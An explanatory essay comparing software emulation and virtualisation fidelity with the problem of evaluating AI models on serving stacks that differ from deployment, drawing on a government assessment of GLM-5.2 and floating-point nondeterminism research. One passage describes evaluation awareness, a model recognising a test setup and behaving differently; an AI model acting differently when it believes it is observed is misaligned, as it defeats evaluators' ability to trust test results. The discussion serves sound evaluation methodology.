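# Native and emulated execution as a model for where AI systems should be evaluated

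## The question, and the layers between a model and its test

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, or how safely it behaves when, for example, someone asks it for help with a cyberattack. Evaluators often run these tests on different hardware and software from those that serve the model to the public, so they have to judge how far the scores apply to the public system. Computing has a similar, older problem. A program can run natively, on the kind of machine its developers built it for, or under emulation, on a different machine with software that imitates the original. Engineers have long measured how much speed and accuracy are lost under emulation.

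A Mac application built for Intel Macs consists of Intel instructions, which those machines execute directly. Newer Macs have Apple's own chips, which use different instructions, so a program called Rosetta first translates the application and the system then launches the translation. According to Apple's *About the Rosetta translation environment*, this is "mostly transparent" to the user, although translated applications may sometimes launch or run more slowly.

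The parallel case is GLM-5.2, a language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Z.ai also offers the model to customers through its own service and has published its own test scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that its parent agency, NIST, now calls CAISSI, downloaded the same file and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests run through Z.ai's service "may lead to different results", especially tests of security and safeguards.

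If Rosetta is the right comparison, CAISI's scores describe the model that Z.ai's customers use, apart from some difference in speed. Otherwise, evaluators may have to test the service itself, including everything Z.ai has put between the model file and the customer.

### Native runs, emulators, virtual machines and sandboxes

A native program runs without translation on the kind of machine its developers built it for. An emulated program runs on a different machine, through software that imitates the original one. The simplest emulator is an interpreter, which reads the program one instruction at a time, works out what each instruction would have done to the original machine's memory, and makes the same change in a software copy of that memory.

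Binary translation does the same job faster. The translator rewrites whole stretches of the program into the new machine's instructions, either before the program runs or while it is running, and the processor executes the rewritten code at full speed. Rosetta works this way. Interpreters and binary translators are both kinds of translation layer, which is software that converts requests or instructions meant for one system into those of another.

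Like an emulator, a virtual machine presents a program with a computer that exists only in software, but it usually has the same kind of processor as the physical computer under it. Most instructions therefore run directly on the real chip, and a supervising program steps in only when an instruction would affect control of the whole machine. A sandbox is any isolated computing environment. In AI testing, it lets a model run commands and edit files without touching anything outside. Evaluators may build one from a virtual machine or something lighter, and the programs inside it may well run natively.

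Fidelity is how closely a run through a layer reproduces what the native run would have done. *SiliconBench* (2026), a benchmark of software for running language models on desktop computers, uses the word in nearly this sense when it compares results from Apple machines with those from an Nvidia reference system running the same weights. Equivalence means that two setups behave the same way, exactly or within a stated margin.

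Engineers who build serving systems sometimes use "emulation" to mean something different. *LLM-Emu* (2026) keeps the real serving software and replaces only the computation on the graphics processor, so developers can study delays and queues without expensive hardware. Such a system imitates how long a model takes to respond, but it can't be used to evaluate the quality of the model's answers.

### How a language model produces text

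A language model at rest is a file of numbers, the weights, which its developer fixes during training. The file is not a program in the ordinary sense, since it holds no instructions for a processor. A separate program, the inference engine, loads the weights and does the arithmetic. It produces text in a loop:

1. The engine cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
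2. It runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. Out comes one score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 scores.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token.
4. It adds that token to the end of the text and goes back to the second step, until it picks a special token that marks the end or hits a length limit.

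The conversion in the third step follows a short formula. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At 0.5 the first token's share rises to 87 percent. At zero, by convention, the engine always takes the token with the highest score, a method with the name greedy decoding.

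Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different choice early on can change the rest of an answer. The stopping rule, which is not part of the model's weights, also matters. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems several times, changing only the length limit. With a limit of 8 tokens, the model scored 0.08 percent, which on its own would suggest that it cannot do arithmetic. With 256 tokens it scored 51.55 percent, though 59.2 percent of its answers still broke off at the limit. With 1,024 it scored 93.18 percent.

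### The stack from chip to product

The deployed stack is everything between the weights and the user in actual use. An evaluator's stack has mostly the same layers, with different contents. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows what an evaluator has to choose.

| Layer, from the bottom | What it does | CAISI's choice for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Performs the arithmetic | Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 processors in the cloud |
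| Inference engine | Loads the weights, computes scores, picks tokens | 8-bit weights, with the developer's recommended settings |
| API | Takes requests from other programs and returns text | CAISI's own servers, no outside service |
| Scaffold | Turns the model into an agent by supplying prompts, tools, memory and a loop | The standard agent in Inspect, a testing framework |
| Sandbox | Holds the files and programs the agent works on | In one test, flawed builds of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome |
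| Product | Wraps the model in an application with its own instructions, filters and limits | None |

A model's serving configuration consists of the chip, the inference engine, the sampling settings and the limits. It includes how many bits each weight uses, how many users' requests the engine processes together (batching), and which earlier results it keeps for reuse (caching). CAISI picked the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 over the 16-bit original because Z.ai itself appears to serve the 8-bit version.

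Some of these layers lie beneath the model and some around it. Suppose two setups receive exactly the same sequence of tokens. If their scores for the next token differ, the cause lies beneath the model, in the chip, the engine or the precision of the numbers. Layers around the model change which tokens go in, or what happens in the world after the tokens come out, but they don't change how the scores are calculated. Temperature and length limits are borderline cases, because they change the text without changing the scores.

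Differences in the layers beneath or around a model can change its test results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing only the engine beneath one model altered how often attacks got past its safety training. CAISI added a short instruction on answer format, supplied by Z.ai, to its mathematics questions and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

An API can fall on both sides, because the company behind it chooses the hardware and may also rewrite or drop parts of a request. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, divides the layers differently. It counts the prompt, scaffold, execution environment and scoring as benchmark setup, and everything from the API down to the hardware as model access. This split follows what evaluators control, since they can choose the prompt and scaffold but have to accept whatever engine and chips an outside provider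 uses.

Scaffolds differ even when a benchmark's rules are fixed. In ExploitBench, a model has up to 300 rounds to turn known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with an agent it had tuned to match the benchmark's public version. Z.ai tested the model's successor with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). A gap between the two scores would therefore reflect both the change of model and the change of scaffold.

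Scoring is part of the test only, and customers never encounter it. Verma applied three rules for finding the final number in each answer to the same fixed set of answers, and accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent depending on the rule. The choice of scoring rule can change a published figure more than many changes to the underlying system.

### The argument from emulation

To apply the comparison, treat the weights as the program and the deployed stack as its native machine. Any other setup, whether a different engine or a simulated office full of fake email, then plays the part of the emulator. The argument for trusting a score from such a setup has four premises:

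1. The model has one correct behaviour, defined apart from any machine.
2. The layer passes inputs and outputs through unchanged.
3. A slower or tighter run costs time and not score.
4. The model does not act differently because it notices the layer.

So a score obtained through a layer holds for the deployed system.

This comparison is something to test, and no particular author holds it as a thesis. Verma comes close to denying it, arguing that inference is part of the measurement and "not a transparent channel between a checkpoint and a number" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). Rosetta is a good example for seeing what each premise requires, because even there some of the premises hold only with exceptions.

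The first premise holds almost by definition for an Intel program, because a published specification states what every instruction must do and an engineer can check an emulator's result against it. A model's closest equivalent to a specification is its weights together with the formulas of its network. Experiments are needed to determine whether these fix a single output once real chips have rounded the numbers. If they do not, the deployed stack is only one of several ways to run the model, and its output cannot be treated as the correct one by default. Two setups then agree if their outputs match within a margin.

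On the second premise, according to an article in ACM Queue, the main challenge for software that runs virtual machines is to present the real hardware in a "safe, transparent, and efficient way". Rosetta mostly meets that standard. It translates ordinary Intel instructions, including the AVX and AVX2 vector instructions, but not the later AVX-512 set. It also doesn't handle extensions to the operating system's kernel, or applications that themselves create virtual Intel computers. These gaps tend to be easy to spot, since a program that depends on a missing instruction will usually crash. Gaps in a layer around a language model can be much harder to notice. If an API drops a setting, the model still answers in fluent sentences, and the evaluator may record a somewhat lower score without suspecting a problem.

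The third premise has a precedent in the theory of virtual machines. The standard definition, from 1974, requires a program to have the same effect on a virtual machine as on the bare machine, except for differences caused by timing or by the amount of memory and other resources available. This exemption is harmless for a spreadsheet, which shows the same total a second later, but it can matter for AI agents because their tests usually have budgets. CAISI capped its agents at 500,000 or 1 million tokens on most agent benchmarks, counting input tokens less than output tokens. When a run stops at its cap, a tighter cap can lower the score, as in Verma's experiment.

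Ordinary software can break the fourth premise too. Apple documents a flag that a program can read to learn whether it is running under Rosetta. The flag is 1 for a translated process and 0 for a native one. A programmer can write code that behaves differently in the two cases, and anyone who inspects the code can find the branch. A language model can behave differently without such a branch, because it may recognize from a prompt or an implausibly tidy file system that it is in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The clue usually lies in the layers around the model, so a perfect copy of Z.ai's chips and engine would not remove it.

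Evaluators do check parts of the argument. To rule out errors in its configuration, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) did the same with GPQA-Diamond alone. Such a match is decent evidence that the layers beneath the model are working correctly, but weaker evidence about long agent tasks. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it thinks is likely due to differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. A match on science questions also provides little evidence about safeguards, because a filter in the developer's service could block a request that the bare model would answer.

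### The rival advice, and what it needs

An evaluator who doubts these premises can try to do without the layer. Advice in that direction comes from Singapore's AI safety institute. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it, and asks for tests that fit the system's purpose and reflect real user interactions. The strictest version of this advice would be to test only the deployed stack. Nobody then has to show that another engine or scaffold is faithful, although the model may still recognise a test from its content. What the strict version needs is a fifth premise:

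5. The deployed stack is one identifiable thing, which stays the same between test and use.

GLM-5.2 complicates this because customers can use it through Z.ai, through other companies that host the weights, or on their own machines, where they can also remove its refusals. CAISI had to decide which of these users it was testing for. It added no outside safeguards to the model, to match what someone hosting it privately would get.

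Even a closed model, whose weights stay under its developer's control, may need more than one test setup. CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, a setup unavailable to the public, because refusals in the public version would have hidden what the models could do. It then measured both models' safeguards in the public configuration.

Sometimes evaluators have little say in the choice. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The way the model was hosted let them run only some of their cyber tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of its overall cyber capability is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates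 for other models.

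## What emulation costs in speed and fidelity

The argument from emulation is strongest for ordinary programs, because engineers can run the same program natively and through an emulation layer, then compare the running times and results. Much of the recent work concerns running programs for x86, the instruction set of Intel's processors, on Arm chips like those in newer Macs. Both kinds of chip can compute the same things, but they differ in details such as what they record about each calculation and the order in which their writes reach memory. A translator has to make up for these differences in software or get help from the hardware.

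### Turning x86 instructions into Arm instructions

An x86 instruction can subtract 132 from AX, the lowest 16 bits of a register, which is one of the few 64-bit storage slots inside the processor. If AX holds 100, the result is −32, which wraps round to 65,504 in 16 bits. The register's other 48 bits don't change. The instruction also updates six flags, which are single bits that record something about the result. Here it turns the carry flag on because the subtraction had to borrow, and the zero flag off because the result isn't zero.

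The translator identifies each instruction from its bytes, looks up everything that instruction does, and writes Arm instructions with the same effect. *ElevatorII* (Chen, McGowan and Franz, 2026) describes a translator of the same name that keeps each x86 register in a separate Arm register, using 32 for the ordinary and vector registers and one more for the flags. For a 16-bit subtraction, the translated code subtracts, cuts the result down to 16 bits, and joins it to the upper 48 bits of the register's old value. It then computes the flags and continues to the translation of the next instruction.

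Emulating x86 status flags can take more work than emulating the arithmetic. An x86 processor sets six flags as a by-product of almost every calculation, and the standard Arm flags match only four of them. The next calculation usually overwrites the flags before any instruction reads them, so translators look ahead and leave out the unread ones. When a conditional jump comes right after the calculation it depends on, ElevatorII can often use Arm's own flags. Both methods work only if the translator can identify which instructions come next.

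A simple jump contains its destination, but with a computed jump the program works out the destination as it runs. This happens whenever a function returns to the code that called it. The destination is an address in the original x86 program, and the translated code is stored elsewhere, so the emulator has to look the address up in a table. The look-up takes time and bypasses the processor circuit that predicts where a return will lead. On four of their eleven benchmarks, Chen and colleagues counted 7 to 27 times as many wrong predictions as in the native run.

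QEMU, a general-purpose open-source emulator, and Box64, which specialises in x86 programs on Arm, translate code while the program runs. They translate each stretch of code when the program first reaches it and keep the result for reuse. At the time of translation, the destination of the jump that led there is already known.

A translator that translates a program before it runs must first find the code. x86 instructions vary in length, up to 15 bytes, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where one starts reading, and a program file may mix data with its instructions. No method can find the code correctly in every program, because the task is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. According to Chen and colleagues, Rosetta finds the code by rules of thumb and, while the program runs, translates any jump destinations it missed.

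ElevatorII starts a translation at every byte of the program's code section, so any address there that a jump could reach already has a translation. Its output is 51 times as large as natively compiled code, and about 97 percent of that output is code that Chen and colleagues could not trace a path to, including overlapping readings of the same bytes.

### Memory order, and a switch in the hardware

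Programs that use several processor cores at once are harder to emulate. Suppose one core writes a message into memory and then sets a flag that means "ready". A second core checks the flag and then reads the message. On an x86 processor, if the second core finds the flag set, it will also find the new message. An Arm processor may let the two writes, or the two reads, take effect in the opposite order, so the second core may see the flag set and still read the old message.

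The x86 rule is called total store ordering, or TSO. It keeps memory operations in program order, except that a read may overtake an earlier write to a different address. Programs compiled for x86 often rely on the chip to enforce this order and contain no instructions to enforce it themselves. If a translator ignores the difference, the translated program may work thousands of times and then fail once, when memory operations on two cores happen to conflict. A translator can fix this in software by inserting fences, instructions that force the operations into order, but fences slow the program down. ElevatorII does not yet have a fix and handles only single-threaded programs.

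To support Rosetta, Apple added a control bit to each core of its M Series processors that switches the core from Arm's memory rules to the stricter TSO. Khayet and Morrison (2026), in *Arm Weak Memory Consistency on Apple Silicon*, used this switch to measure how much TSO alone slows programs. They ran 49 applications on the same chips in both modes. The mean slowdown under TSO was 4.2 percent across all 49. Without seven outliers that slowed severely, the mean was 1.9 percent and the largest slowdown was 11.5 percent.

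Earlier measurements on Apple's M1 chip showed much larger slowdowns, averaging 8.94 percent on one set of benchmarks and 22 percent on another. Khayet and Morrison traced the severe cases in their own suite to quirks in Apple's design, such as its handling of certain overlapping reads and writes. Small changes to the affected programs reduced the mean slowdown for the full suite to 1.9 percent. The slowdown is small because in TSO mode the chip still reorders memory operations when no other core could observe the change, and backs out when one might. The hardware can therefore enforce, with little slowdown, a rule that software can enforce only with slow and error-prone fences. The study covers only Apple's smaller, single-die chips and measures only running time, so the effect on energy use may differ.

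### How much slower

Measurements of complete layers go back to the 1970s, when IBM's System/370 mainframes ran virtual machines. Their range is wide.

| Layer | Workload | Time relative to a native run |
|---|---|---|
| Early System/370 virtual machines | Slowest of some early benchmarks | About 4.8 times (21 percent of native speed) |
| Rosetta 2, in 2020 | Geekbench | About 1.3 times (78 to 79 percent of native speed) |
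| QEMU 6.1, emulating a whole computer | SPEC CINT2006 | 18.7 times |
| QEMU 8.2.2, emulating one program, in 2026 | 11 programs from SPEC CPU 2026 | 12.7 times |
| Box64 0.4.1, in 2026 | The same 11 programs | 2.53 times |
| ElevatorII without a profile, in 2026 | The same 11 programs | 3.40 times |
| ElevatorII with a profile, in 2026 | The same 11 programs | 2.48 times |

Only the last four rows can be compared fairly, because Chen and colleagues ran the same programs on one Arm server. The native versions took just under an hour in total. ElevatorII with a profile and Box64 each took about two and a half hours, and QEMU took twelve and a half hours. Rosetta's better figure comes from a different benchmark and from Apple's own chips, which have features that help run translated code, so it does not prove that Rosetta is the better translator. Emulating a whole computer takes more work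 than emulating one program, because the emulator must also imitate the memory hardware and devices.

ElevatorII's best figure relies on profiles, which record the jumps a program takes in a trial run. The translator uses a profile to produce a second, faster version of the program. Chen and colleagues collected their profiles on the same inputs they used for timing. On other inputs, the program may take jumps it didn't take in the trial run, and those parts would run at the slower pace. For new inputs, it is probably fair to expect a running time between 2.48 and 3.40 times native.

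The slowdown also varies widely between programs. ElevatorII with a profile took 1.4 times as long as native on Stockfish, a chess program, and 6.9 times as long on ns-3, a network simulator. Box64 took 1.5 and 8.0 times as long, respectively. The suite average is therefore of little use to an engineer setting a time limit for one program. Three of the suite's fourteen programs are missing from the results because they use a C++ error-handling mechanism that ElevatorII does not yet support.

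A slow run can still be faithful. Chen and colleagues also translated versions of three programs whose control flow they had scrambled. The translated SQLite database took about three times as long to run as the scrambled native version, but every translated program produced the same output as its unscrambled original.

### Where emulators and chips disagree

Some failures of fidelity are easy to detect. Rosetta doesn't support AVX-512 vector instructions, so Apple tells developers to have their programs check whether the instructions are available before using them. A program that checks can use other code instead. Rosetta does handle programs that generate new code while they run, which ElevatorII can't. But Apple will offer Rosetta as a general tool only through macOS 27 and then plans to keep just a part of it for old games, so people may still need a program after the translation layer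 it depends on is gone.

Silent differences take more work to find. The usual method is differential testing, which runs the same instruction on the emulator and a real chip from the same starting state, then compares the registers, flags and memory. *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators* (2021) compared QEMU 5.1.0 with four Arm chips on about 2.77 million test instructions and found different behavior on 5.6 percent of the instructions.

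About 99 percent of these differences arose where Arm's manual leaves the behaviour open, so neither side was wrong. Bugs in QEMU accounted for 0.4 percent of the differences, or roughly two in every ten thousand test instructions. Ordinary programs should run into these differences even less often, because the test instructions came from Arm's machine-readable specification, which includes odd combinations that a compiler would hardly ever produce. The test covered what ordinary applications may do. *EXAMINER-PRO*, a follow-up by Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, extended the method to instructions that run with the operating system's privileges.

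An emulator has no single native result to reproduce where the processor's manual leaves the result undefined. Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) note in *sail-x86* that some result bits that Intel's manual leaves undefined differ between processors, and can differ even between the performance and efficiency cores of one processor. An emulator can therefore match one chip and disagree with another. Programs are not supposed to depend on such bits, but Ueyama and Shinagawa found a case where Linux relies on behaviour that the manual leaves undefined, so an emulator could follow the manual exactly and still break Linux.

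An emulator's developer also has to decide whether to copy known faults in the chip. *Emulation-Completeness of Programming Languages* (2026) argues that the strictest kind of emulation should copy any fault the program could observe. Such an emulator would therefore reproduce crashes, endless loops and the diagnostic files that a crash leaves behind. An emulator that quietly repairs a fault lets the program tell that it is not on the real machine, as Rosetta's flag does openly. Repairing the fault is better for someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work, but it invalidates the test for someone who wants to know how the spreadsheet behaves on the faulty machine.

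Differential testing can miss bugs that both implementations share. *VSpector* (2026) describes a tool that checks processor designs directly against the written specification of RISC-V, an open instruction set. Researchers used it to find 25 bugs in XiangShan, a RISC-V processor design that its developers normally test against NEMU, a simulator they also maintain. Nine of the bugs were also in NEMU, so both gave the same wrong answer and comparing them revealed nothing. NEMU handled another nine correctly, but a comparison could have caught those only with carefully constructed test programs. Agreement between two setups is weaker evidence when the same people built both, or when one borrows from the other.

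### Testing the very program that will run

Chen and colleagues give another argument for translating everything in advance, which concerns testing more than speed. They consider old programs whose source code no longer exists, for instance a program that needs a processor no longer on sale. People trust the program because they have tested that exact file for years. Any translation of it is a new program, so someone has to verify its behaviour again.

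A translator that works while the program runs produces no finished file to test. QEMU and Box64 generate Arm code as they go, and that code depends on which parts of the program run and when. If something goes wrong, an engineer may struggle to recreate the code that was running at the time. ElevatorII produces a complete Arm program that runs without a translator. The engineer can test that program directly and ship the same bytes, so nobody has to trust the translator.

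This is similar to the advice to test an AI system in the form in which people use it. The argument is sound within limits, but Chen and colleagues overstate it slightly when they speak of testing the output exhaustively. Nobody can try every possible input to a sizeable program, so a rare wrong translation could survive the tests. The file also uses libraries on the machine it runs on, and those may change after testing. The faster version that ElevatorII makes from a profile is a different file from the first, so the tests have to come after that step. The method does remove doubt about whether the code under test and the code in service are the same.

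### Equivalence, as Popek and Goldberg defined it

The differences so far are practical ones. The computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg, who wrote the 1974 definition of a virtual machine, asked in general terms when a layer can be faithful, and answered for one important case. Their subject was the virtual machine monitor, the program that supervises a virtual machine and whatever runs in it, often a whole operating system. They required three properties of it:

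- **Equivalence:** a program runs as it would on the bare machine, timing and resources aside.
- **Resource control:** the program can't change how much memory or other resources it has without going through the monitor.
- **Efficiency:** the hardware directly executes every instruction that poses no danger to the other two properties.

Emulators such as QEMU and Rosetta execute none of the original instructions directly, so they fail the efficiency requirement. The equivalence requirement still makes sense for them.

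The exception for timing exists because the monitor's interventions make certain sequences of instructions take longer. A program that depends on some piece of work taking a fixed time may then give a wrong result. Popek and Goldberg assume in their proof that no such program is running.

The exception for resources arises because the monitor takes up memory. A program's request for more memory may therefore fail where it would have succeeded on the bare machine. Popek and Goldberg suggest comparing the virtual machine with a smaller real computer that has only as much memory as the monitor can offer. The program should behave identically on those two. The standard is still strict, but it is now relative to the smaller computer rather than the full machine. Anyone who tests software with less memory than it will have in service, as can happen in a sandbox for AI agents, would have to ask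 whether the result applies to the machine used in service or only to a smaller one.

Robin and Irvine's *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine* (2000) adds missing devices as a third exception, because a program that expects a device the virtual machine lacks will behave differently.

### Why trapping secures equivalence

Computers of the time had two modes, supervisor mode for the operating system and user mode for everything else. Popek and Goldberg's condition depends on what an instruction does in each mode.

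An instruction is privileged if the chip's designers made it work in supervisor mode but trap in user mode. When an instruction traps, the processor stops before carrying it out, saves its current state and passes control to the monitor at a fixed place in memory. An instruction is sensitive if what it does could reveal the monitor to the program or interfere with the monitor's control. Some sensitive instructions change the mode or the amount of memory available. Others give a result that depends on the mode or on where the program is in real memory. Instructions that are not sensitive are called innocuous.

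Theorem 1 states that one can build a virtual machine monitor for any conventional computer of that generation if

sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions

that is, if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because some machines that fail it can still support a monitor in other ways.

The proof compares two computers. Let *S* be the state of the bare machine: the contents of memory, the mode, the position in the program and the limits of the memory the program may use. Let *f*(*S*) be the matching state of a machine with a monitor. There the program's memory sits *k* places higher, because the monitor fills the first *k* places, and the processor is in user mode whatever the program's own mode should be. The monitor is faithful if, for every sequence of instructions *e*, there is a sequence *e*′ on the second machine such that

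*f*(*e*(*S*)) = *e*′(*f*(*S*))

Running the program on the bare machine and then converting the final state must give the same result as converting the starting state and then running the program under the monitor. The results are compared when the program halts, rather than after an equal number of steps, because the monitor may need many instructions to do the work of one.

It is enough to prove the equation for single instructions, because if each step preserves the match between the two machines, so does any finite sequence of steps. The result of an innocuous instruction does not depend on the mode or on where the program sits in memory, so the hardware can run it directly and the equation holds. The theorem assumes that every sensitive instruction traps. The monitor then computes what the instruction would have done on the bare machine and makes the same change to the program's virtual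 state. It can always do this because the machine has a finite number of states, so in the worst case the monitor could look up the result in a very large table.

The theorem does not guarantee any particular speed. System/370 met its condition, yet early virtual machines on it ran some benchmarks at as little as 21 percent of native speed, partly because trapping and imitating an instruction takes much longer than executing it. IBM later added special hardware for the most troublesome cases, which roughly doubled the speed.

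The Intel Pentium does not meet this condition. Robin and Irvine examined all of its roughly 250 instructions and found seventeen that are sensitive but not privileged. One of them, POPF, loads a set of bits, including the one that controls whether the processor responds to interrupts. An operating system can use it to turn interrupts off during work that must not be interrupted. Under a monitor, the operating system runs without the privilege to change that bit. If it executes POPF to change it, the Pentium leaves the bit as it was without alerting the monitor, so the monitor can't intervene and the operating system continues as if interrupts were off.

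SMSW, another of the seventeen instructions, reads the processor's status. An operating system that should be in the Pentium's simple start-up mode would read the real processor's status, find a different mode, and might shut down. An engineer can at least notice a shutdown. POPF is worse because the program continues with a false assumption and may fail much later, somewhere else.

Monitors for the Pentium avoided the problem by examining code before it ran and placing a breakpoint before every dangerous instruction. Robin and Irvine thought this was too complicated for a highly secure system and proposed changing the chip. Starting in 2005, Intel and AMD added processor extensions that let a monitor take control in these cases. Like Apple's switch for memory order, the extensions made it easy to do in hardware what had been difficult in software.

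### What a written specification makes possible

Popek and Goldberg could prove equivalence because they knew exactly what each instruction does to the state of the machine. For a real processor, that knowledge starts in the manufacturer's manual. The x86 manual lists 4,218 instructions, counting each variant separately. Ueyama and Shinagawa's sail-x86 restates 4,043 of them, or 96 percent, in a formal language that a computer can execute. The same text serves as both an emulator and a set of definitions for mathematical proofs.

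Ueyama and Shinagawa checked their model for mistakes by running about 140,000 tests on each of two real processors, one from Intel and one from AMD. Each test started the processor and the emulator in the same state, ran an instruction on both and compared the results. For an addition, they tried thirty values for each of the two inputs, including the extremes where errors tend to occur, giving 900 combinations at each of four sizes. They treated any difference as an error in their model, but did not compare bits that the manual leaves undefined.

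Ueyama and Shinagawa also started whole operating systems on the emulator, including Linux, FreeBSD and Windows 95, and found errors that tests of single instructions had missed. One error affected memory accesses that cross the boundary between two pages, the blocks into which an operating system divides memory. The emulator located the first page correctly but then read on as if the second page came directly after it, although that page could be anywhere. The small tests had all used one continuous region of memory, so the error appeared only when Linux placed neighbouring pages far apart and the emulator corrupted its memory.

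An emulator generated from the specification can also be made faster without changing what its instructions mean. Linux took 681 seconds to start on an emulator built with the standard tool. Ueyama and Shinagawa wrote a tool that produces a faster emulator, which cut the time to 33 seconds. They then checked that the operating systems behaved the same on both versions.

With a formal specification, one can sometimes prove that two pieces of code are equivalent for every input, which no number of tests can establish. Ueyama and Shinagawa took 5,446 short blocks of code from widely used programs and asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write shorter versions. The model proposed 789. A program that searches for contradictions proved 714 of them equivalent to the originals and refuted 41 by finding an input on which the two versions differ. The checker ran out of time on 29, and the last 5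 were not valid code. In 39 of the 41 refuted cases, the model had deleted an instruction that looked useless within the block but that later code depended on.

When an emulator and a chip give different results for an x86 instruction, an engineer can usually check the manual to see which is wrong. The manual does far more to make equivalence attainable than any similarity between the machines. But Ueyama and Shinagawa found an error in Intel's manual, and their formal definitions do not cover the order in which one core's writes become visible to the others. The definitions also leave out floating-point arithmetic, the calculation with rounded decimal-like numbers that makes up most of the work of running a language model. For that, sail-x86 calls ordinary C and C++ functions, and for instructions that are approximate by design, the tests accept any answer close enough to the chip's.

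## Whether a model has one correct output

The argument from emulation starts from the premise that a model has one correct behaviour, defined independently of any machine. This would be true in exact arithmetic, because the model's weights and formulas give exactly one score for each possible next token. But real processors round almost every number they compute, and the rounded result can depend on the order of the operations.

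### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Some of the bits, called the mantissa, hold the leading digits, and others hold the exponent, which sets the scale of the number. The 16-bit format FP16 has ten mantissa bits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2,048 but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096.

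Suppose a processor has to add 2,048, 1 and 1 in FP16. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 2,049, which FP16 can't hold. This is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2,048. Adding the second 1 gives 2,048 again. If the processor adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 2,048 plus 2 is 2,050, which FP16 holds exactly. Both orders follow the format's rules but give different totals.

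Many language models run in BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of sizes but has only seven mantissa bits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.0078. If the 1 is added second, each small number is rounded away and the total is exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32, with 23 mantissa bits, gives the same total in either order for these three numbers.

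Using more bits per number reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* takes eight numbers that should add up to zero, sums them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals, most of them extremely close to zero. A language model does the same kind of addition, on long lists of products, for almost every intermediate number it computes.

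### From a rounding error to a different answer

The output of each layer of a network is the input to the next, so a small difference early on can grow. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, a comparison of inference engines, David Pape, Jonathan Evertz and Lea Schönherr traced such differences through every layer. They found that slight differences built up across the layers, with no single layer responsible, until a different token had the highest score at some point in the text.

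Under greedy decoding, two runs of a model on the same question can diverge only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In a second run on the same question, after identical text, "have" got 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the two runs continued with different words.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the next token, 992 of the answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". At 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces were correct. In a mathematics problem, a split like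 this can lead to different reasoning and a different result.

Flips of this kind are rare for any one token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them with other requests arriving at the same server. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but the two texts rarely matched again after the first mismatch. Longer outputs have more chances to diverge, so the problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

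### What changes the order or the rounding

Even without random sampling, an inference server can give different answers to the same request, mostly because the set of requests from other users changes from one moment to the next. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a common explanation, that the many small processors inside a graphics chip may finish in a different order each time, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical bits every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would normally return the same answers.

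Engines process requests in batches because this makes better use of the chip. The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the graphics processor. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers for each request on a chip with two processing units. With one request, the kernel splits the work between the units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each unit has enough to do, so it handles whole requests and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. The two orders can round differently, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. In Popek and Goldberg's terms, addition is then a sensitive instruction that no monitor traps.

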